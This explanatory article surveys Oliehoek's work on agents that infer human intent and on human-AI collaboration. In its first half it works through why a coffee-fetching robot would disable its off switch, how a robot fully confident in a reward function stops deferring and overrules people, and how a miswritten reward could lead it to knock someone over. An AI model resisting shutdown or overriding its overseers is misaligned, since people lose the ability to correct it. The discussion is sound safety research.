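In the last part of the Utrecht talk, Oliehoek described a way to make agents coherent and then explained why it worried him. He began with Voyager, a 2024 system by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues in which ChatGPT plays the video game Minecraft by writing code. Voyager builds its own library of plans as it plays, whereas programmers used to write such libraries by hand.

A household robot could work in a similar way. When someone asks it to fetch coffee, a language model writes the code for an MDP, including the reward function. A planner solves the MDP, and the robot carries out the resulting policy. The planner provides the coherence that Ash lacked, but it optimizes whatever reward function the language model wrote. If that function rewards a delivered cup and leaves out the people in the kitchen, the policy with the highest reward may involve knocking one of them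 over. A better planner increases this risk because it finds more ways to collect the reward.

Oliehoek also asks whether the robot would stop people from switching it off. He takes this "off-switch problem" from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Suppose delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1, being switched off earns 0, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch the robot off before it delivers. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.8. If it first spends one step disabling the switch, it is sure to deliver the coffee, but one step later, which is worth 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9. Disabling the switch gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of a shutdown is above 10%. The robot has this incentive even without a wish to survive, because its reward function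 counts a shutdown only as lost coffee.

### When to ask

On the same slide, Oliehoek wrote "I believe there are solutions!" and listed three: the robot should constantly reason about what people really intend, ask for clarification where needed, and act only when certain. He added that building these habits into current AI needs "(much) more work". His own work in this area includes *MORAL*, a 2022 paper listed on his website and written with Markus Peschl, Arkady Zgonnikov and Luciano Siebert. It is about aligning AI with human norms through active learning, where the learner chooses what to ask about.

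The slide has no formula for when to ask, but an example with invented numbers shows how the remedies fit together. A robot has to fetch one of two objects, earning +1 for the right one and −1 for the wrong one. Asking always produces a correct answer but delays the reward by one step, so it is worth 0.9. If the robot is 70% sure which object the person wants, acting at once is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so it should ask. At 95%, acting is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, the same as asking, and above that the robot should act.

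How sure the robot has to be depends on the harm it could do and on how long an answer takes. If the wrong object carries a penalty of L and the answer takes *k* steps, the robot should act without asking once its confidence is above (0.9ᵏ + L) / (1 + L). If nobody can answer, its only alternative is to do nothing, which has a reward of 0, and the threshold falls to L / (1 + L).

| Penalty for the wrong object | Answer takes one step | Answer takes five steps | Nobody can answer |
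|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 96.3% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

"Only act when certain" therefore has to mean that an agent needs more confidence when the possible harm is greater. If it meant complete certainty, a rover out of contact would never move. But in the coffee case, the language model sets the penalty for harm. If it sets the penalty at 1 when the true harm is 100, the robot will act at 96% confidence and lose about 3 on average. The remedies help when the robot is uncertain, and here it has no uncertainty about the penalty.

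### What happens when the robot is sure

The main objection to this approach is that the robot's reason to defer disappears as it learns. Suppose it asks every morning whether its owner wants tea or coffee, starts with a uniform prior, and always hears "coffee". After *n* mornings, its confidence in coffee is (n + 1) / (n + 2). This reaches 95% after 18 mornings, and the robot stops asking after the nineteenth. Similarly, if the robot is sure enough that it knows better than the person at the switch, it expects to gain by ignoring a shutdown command. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem "fully updated deference".

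The robot may also be confident about the wrong reward function. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructed cases in which the robot loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command because programmers made a mistake in the set of reward functions it considers possible. More evidence doesn't help if that set excludes the true reward function.

Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel had analysed the incentive in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to stop it. They proved that if the robot is unsure what the person wants and believes the person will choose rationally, it never expects to lose by leaving the decision to them.

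With the numbers from the fetching example and no delay, a robot that is 70% sure gets an expected value of 0.4 by acting at once. Letting a perfectly reliable person decide raises this to 0.7, because the person stops every mistake. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, the expected value is 0.7 − e, so the robot should defer as long as *e* is below 30%. More generally, this robot defers while the person is less likely to be wrong than it is, so a robot that is 99% sure will overrule anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time.

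This is harmless if the robot's confidence is justified, as Russell's side can reply, because a robot that really knows what people want doesn't need an off switch. But people want the switch for cases where the confidence is unjustified. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, deals with these cases more directly. They show that a robot that infers what an imperfect person wants can do better than one that follows orders literally, but that its performance suffers when its model of the person is wrong. They study how a robot might detect such errors, and suggest that it should err on the side of obedience.

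Oliehoek's starting point, that the world keeps changing and people's tastes change with it, offers another reply. If the robot counts only the last ten mornings because older evidence may be out of date, its confidence never rises above 11/12, or 92%, and it never stops asking. This protects against a change of taste, but not against the mistake in Carey's examples, where the robot has never considered what the person really wants.

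### OpenAI's version of the same idea

OpenAI has since made a similar principle central to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI says that models must understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". A new part of the Spec explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, which is close to Oliehoek's first remedy.

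The two approaches differ on why an agent should defer to humans. In the off-switch calculation, an agent defers because it is uncertain and stops once it is certain. OpenAI instead sets firm safety boundaries and expects models to accept human oversight however certain they are. In principle, this keeps deference from fading, but training still has to produce models that behave this way. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Reuters story, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec.

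The Spec is also weakest on difficult cases, where Oliehoek's remedies most need detail. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

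## Human-AI teams: the research programme and the experimental evidence

To work out what a person wants, an agent has to learn from that person, but people won't repeat a task thousands of times to train it. Oliehoek works on this problem within Hybrid Intelligence, a Dutch research project on AI systems that collaborate with people.

### The Hybrid Intelligence project

The project runs for ten years on a grant from the Dutch government, which TU Delft puts at €19 million. Frank van Harmelen of VU Amsterdam is its director. In *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence*, he expected it to employ more than 50 PhD students and postdocs at six universities. By 2023 it had seven universities and about 80 PhD students, according to Ammodo's interview *Frank van Harmelen on how humans and machines can work together successfully*.

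Van Harmelen objects to the assumption that AI will replace radiologists, drivers and teachers. Human and artificial intelligence may turn out to be as different as birds and aeroplanes, which would make each a poor substitute for the other. Catholijn Jonker, a Delft professor in the project, compares the ideal system to a sheepdog, which extends what a shepherd can do.

Oliehoek is one of the 26 authors of the project's research plan, *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020). They define hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that achieves goals neither could reach alone, and they divide the work into four aims:

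| Aim | Question | What it requires, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | How can AI systems work in synergy with people? | A model of what a colleague knows, wants and believes |
| Adaptive | How can they learn from people and their surroundings? | Coping with new tasks or preferences without relearning everything |
| Responsible | How can developers ensure that they behave ethically? | Reasoning about laws and values |
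| Explainable | How can people and machines explain their goals and strategies to each other? | Explaining why the system chose one option over another |

The second aim is closest to Oliehoek's own view. Akata and colleagues argue that teams, tasks and preferences change, so an agent has to keep learning during operation to function at all. They also admit that continued learning makes a system harder to keep safe and harder to explain, because explaining a decision requires reconstructing what the system had learned by then.

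### The vacancy and the collaborative AI scientist

In February 2026, Oliehoek advertised for a postdoc to work with him and Jan-Willem van de Meent of the University of Amsterdam on a 13-month contract. The full advertisement, TU Delft's *Postdoc Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Learning to Collaborate with Humans*, includes the rhetorical question of why anyone should build AI that replaces people if they could build AI that collaborates with them.

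The sentences after that question match van Harmelen's article almost word for word, including the hope of "changing the course of the ongoing AI revolution". The version on Oliehoek's own *vacancies* page omits this paragraph and starts with the technical problem. The passage is therefore good evidence of what he has joined and recruits for, but weak evidence that the argument is his own. He did sign a milder version in 2020, the agenda's conclusion that AI research should include systems that collaborate with people "instead of focusing mainly on systems that replace people", which leaves room for both kinds. His involvement also goes beyond signing, as the University of Amsterdam named him as a daily supervisor for another Hybrid Intelligence post in 2024, the *Postdoc on Supporting Human Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*.

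On his home page, Oliehoek gives only one sentence to his long-term aim, which he calls a "collaborative AI scientist". In a similar scenario in the 2020 agenda, a scientist at a drug company wants to know whether a compound might slow the loss of nerve cells. An assistant searches dozens of databases, reads the recent literature and emails researchers who wrote relevant papers, except those who work for competitors. Within a day, the scientist and the assistant establish that the compound has already been tested and failed. Jonker imagines an assistant that goes further, helping to plan the research and eventually earning credit as a co-author.

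Language models can already do much of the searching in this scenario. The harder task for a collaborator would be learning what one particular scientist already knows, which results would change that scientist's mind and when a question is worth an interruption.

### Learning a teammate from scratch

In *Decentralized MCTS via Learned Teammate Models*, Czechowski and Oliehoek (2020) simulated robots that clean a factory floor without communicating. Each robot plans with Monte Carlo tree search, so it has to predict what its teammates will do. At first, it assumes that each teammate follows a simple rule and heads for the place with the most litter relative to its distance.

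In the smallest test, two robots had ten steps to collect eight pieces of litter, some of them in piles of two. Each robot planned as if the other would take the piles, so both went for the single pieces. Together they collected about 5.5 pieces on average. The researchers then recorded 320 runs and trained a neural network to imitate each robot's choices. When one robot planned with this learned model of the other, the average rose to about 7.9. Four robots on a larger map also came close to the best possible result.

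Czechowski and Oliehoek chose maps where they expected the simple rule to fail, and expected little improvement on more ordinary ones. In the tests where new litter appeared at random, the first three rounds of learning helped, but further rounds sometimes made the team perform worse.

They also prove that the team's expected reward never falls from one round to the next, and that the robots eventually reach a Nash equilibrium, where no robot can improve the result by changing only its own policy. The proof assumes that the learned models are perfect, that the robots have enough planning time and that only one robot updates its models in each round. If two update at once, each may adapt to a policy the other has just dropped, and this can repeat forever.

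Both the amount of data and the turn-taking would be hard to reproduce with people. A human partner would have to clean the same floor 320 times to provide as many runs, and keep the same habits throughout. But people usually adapt to a robot while it is adapting to them.

### Building in assumptions about people

TU Delft's advertisement describes the same obstacle. A collaborating agent must adapt to a person from "very few data points", whereas many RL methods need a great deal of experience. The advertisement proposes building in reasonable assumptions about people's goals and behaviour, for example from cognitive psychology. In Bayesian RL, these assumptions become the agent's prior.

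Suppose, for example, that a robot has to predict its partner's choices in 20 situations. If it learns about each situation separately and needs ten observations for each, it needs 200 in all. Now suppose it assumes the partner has one of four equally likely goals and chooses the action that suits that goal 90% of the time. If the partner does something it would do 90% of the time under the first goal but only 10% of the time under any other, the robot's confidence in the first goal rises from 25% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 75%. A second such action raises it to 96% and a third to 99.6%. After three observations, the robot can predict the partner's most likely choice in all 20 situations.

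In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) tried this with assumptions from behavioural research. A "centaur" is a human and an AI that act as a single agent. The AI proposes each action, and the human either accepts it or makes some effort to override it.

In their main example, a self-driving car takes a passenger to a vegan restaurant. The passenger wants to eat healthily but can't resist a doughnut shop at close range. Psychologists describe this kind of inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *t* steps away by 1 + kt. The simulated passenger had a k of 7.5. Suppose the vegan meal is worth 2, a doughnut is worth 1, and the restaurant is three steps beyond the shop:

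| Distance to the doughnut shop | Value of the doughnut now | Value of the vegan meal now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 1 / 38.5 = 0.026 | 2 / 61 = 0.033 |
| 1 step | 1 / 8.5 = 0.118 | 2 / 31 = 0.065 |

The passenger prefers the meal from a distance but the doughnut from close by. The preference would never reverse with the usual discount factor, because three extra steps always reduce the value by the same proportion.

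The car had to infer both k and how much effort the passenger would make to override it. When overriding took very little effort, the passenger always stopped for a doughnut. When it took a lot, the car could drive straight past the shop. In between, the passenger overrode the car on the direct route. The car then learned to take a detour that was two steps longer but avoided the temptation, and the passenger accepted the detour.

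In a second task, the simulated person overestimated how often actions would fail. The AI identified this error within about ten steps, and the pair then did better than the person would have done alone. When the researchers gave the AI the wrong beliefs and the person the right ones, the AI learned from the overrides and did about as well as the person.

These are very small amounts of data, but the tests used simulated people, generated from the same family of models that the AI used to interpret them. The researchers claim only that the method can find a useful model if it starts with a good set of candidates.

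### When the assumptions are wrong

Assumptions reduce the data an agent needs whether or not they are true. In the example with four goals, suppose the partner has a fifth goal that calls for the same three actions. The robot becomes 99.6% sure of the wrong goal just as quickly and, as in Carey's examples, more evidence can't correct it.

Both supervisors of the new postdoc have studied a case where more data doesn't help an observer work out what a person wants. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) describes a ship's captain who can sail to port A, worth 10, or port B, worth 5. The route to A passes through dangerous water, where a mistake earns −100. The captain is under mental strain, expects to make mistakes and chooses B. If the route to B is safe, B is the better choice whenever the chance of a fatal mistake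 on the way to A is above 5/110, or 4.5%. But an observer who assumes that the captain steers perfectly will conclude that the captain prefers B to A. The captain would make the same choice on every voyage, so even infinitely many demonstrations would not correct the observer. The paper defines which reward functions are consistent with the behaviour of someone with such limits. This is a theoretical result, and the observer still has to know what kind of limits the person has.

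Other researchers have measured how much this matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a robot inferred what people wanted from their biased behaviour. Assuming the wrong kind of bias harmed the robot's inferences far more than the biases themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they never considered a larger one further away. A robot that assumes the person is far-sighted but makes occasional random errors will conclude that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

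A robot can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't properly judge a cheaper product, so the robot concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. But some of these mistakes are much less harmful than others, so a designer may be able to err on the safer side.

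The vacancy's plan depends on whether more accurate psychological models of people reliably lead to better inferences about their goals. Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the model of a person can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred goal. But they also identify reasonable conditions under which the error in the goal is at most proportional to the error in the model, and they support their theory with tests on simulated and human data. Under those conditions, each improvement in the model lowers the limit on how wrong the robot's inference can be.

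Another option is to learn from demonstrations without assuming how many different intentions lie behind them. Some methods for learning from several experts who want different things require the programmer to specify that number in advance. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) first group similar demonstrations, then infer a reward function for each group. Their method grouped behaviour and inferred rewards better than an existing method, Ess-InfoGAIL, without being told the number of groups. It still needs a collection of demonstrations, which a new partner can't provide on the first day. But an agent that had already learned such groups from other people might need only a few observations to place a newcomer in one of them.

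### Experiments with real people

No human took part in the robot-cleaning or centaur experiments, so neither shows that an agent can learn to work with a real person. Oliehoek and eight co-authors have built a platform that could help researchers test this. *SHARPIE* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois et al., 2025) describes software that connects existing RL environments and algorithms to a web page where people can take part in experiments. The software records what participants do and works with online recruitment services. The Hybrid Intelligence project paid for it.

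The paper lists eight possible uses. In one, people and agents hunt together in a simulated chase. In another, villagers upstream and downstream of a dam have to agree with its operators on how much water to release, and an agent shows them the consequences of different policies. Aydın and colleagues planned to build only some of these at first, and they report no results from participants. The platform provides some of the shared infrastructure that Oliehoek called for in 2018.

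Others in the field have tested their systems on people. The 2020 agenda mentions an evaluation in which 75 children aged 8 to 11 got to know a robot, and some of the robot's ways of starting a conversation worked much better than others. This study was about interaction design and did not test whether a person and a machine achieve more together.

### Do teams do better?

The best evidence on that question comes from outside Oliehoek's work. By the agenda's definition, a team has to achieve what neither the person nor the AI could alone. Showing that a person does better with AI than without it is not enough, because the AI might do better still on its own.

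Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone applied a similar standard in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The losses were in tasks where people had to make a decision, while tasks where they created something, such as a text, showed more promise. Much depended on which side was stronger to begin with, as two of the experiments show:

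| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse than the AI often overrule it when it is right. Çelikok and colleagues (2022) cite a similar experiment on legal decisions, in which the machine's advice was more accurate than the decisions people made with its help.

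The same paper describes how a team can perform poorly even if the AI understands its partner perfectly. A rover has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. The AI knows that the rover's sensor works well from a distance, but the human thinks it doesn't and insists on driving up to every rock. The AI could measure the same rock repeatedly until the human is convinced, but this may take longer than visiting all the rocks.

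The meta-analysis covers experiments published up to mid-2023, with older AI systems that mostly gave advice and did not adapt to the person. It therefore provides little evidence about the kind of partner Oliehoek wants to build. But AI has improved a great deal since then and now outperforms people at more tasks. In the experiments, teams tended to do worse than the AI alone at tasks of this kind.

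In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a Swedish breast-screening trial in The Lancet. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to have their scans read either by two radiologists or by radiologists with AI support. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Together, these figures imply that screening detected about 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would not have caused harm, so the number of cancers that appear between screenings is an important check on the benefit.

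The trial is strong evidence that radiologists do better with AI than without it. It had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it can't show that radiologists with AI do better than AI alone. It also makes collaboration harder to distinguish from replacement, because interim results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Microsoft instead compared its diagnostic system with generalist physicians working separately from it. The study, which Microsoft presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, was published in Science on 22 October 2026. The system and the physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was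 right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

These results show how hard it would be for a human-AI team to improve on the AI alone, although they don't measure such a team. Suppose a physician works with the system on 100 very hard cases, and their errors are independent. The system gets 17 wrong, and the physician would get about six of those right. Overruling the system in exactly those six cases would raise the score from 83 to 89, but overruling it in a random fifth of all cases would lower the score to about 74. The physician's contribution depends on knowing when to disagree, which is hardest in cases the physician can't solve.

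### Control and responsibility

There are reasons to want a human-AI team besides better results. Akata and colleagues also write that "we do not want to be ruled by machines and their decisions", and that experts need to stay involved because users may trust a system with tasks it can't do. Someone who cares about control could accept a lower score on the 100 cases to have a physician who can stop the system. Experiments can show how much accuracy would be lost, but how much to give up is a question of values.

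Human control also requires more than the ability to override the AI. In the centaur experiments, the researchers required that the human could always overrule the AI. Yet the car still achieves its goal by predicting which detour the passenger will tolerate. This is welcome because the passenger asked for help with eating healthily, but the same method would work just as well for a company that wanted to steer passengers towards its own restaurants.

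Separately, somebody has to answer for mistakes, but this doesn't always require a human on the team. The agenda mentions strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for the harm its system causes even if nobody was careless. A physician who signs off on diagnoses without being able to check them may take the blame for an error they had no real chance to prevent.
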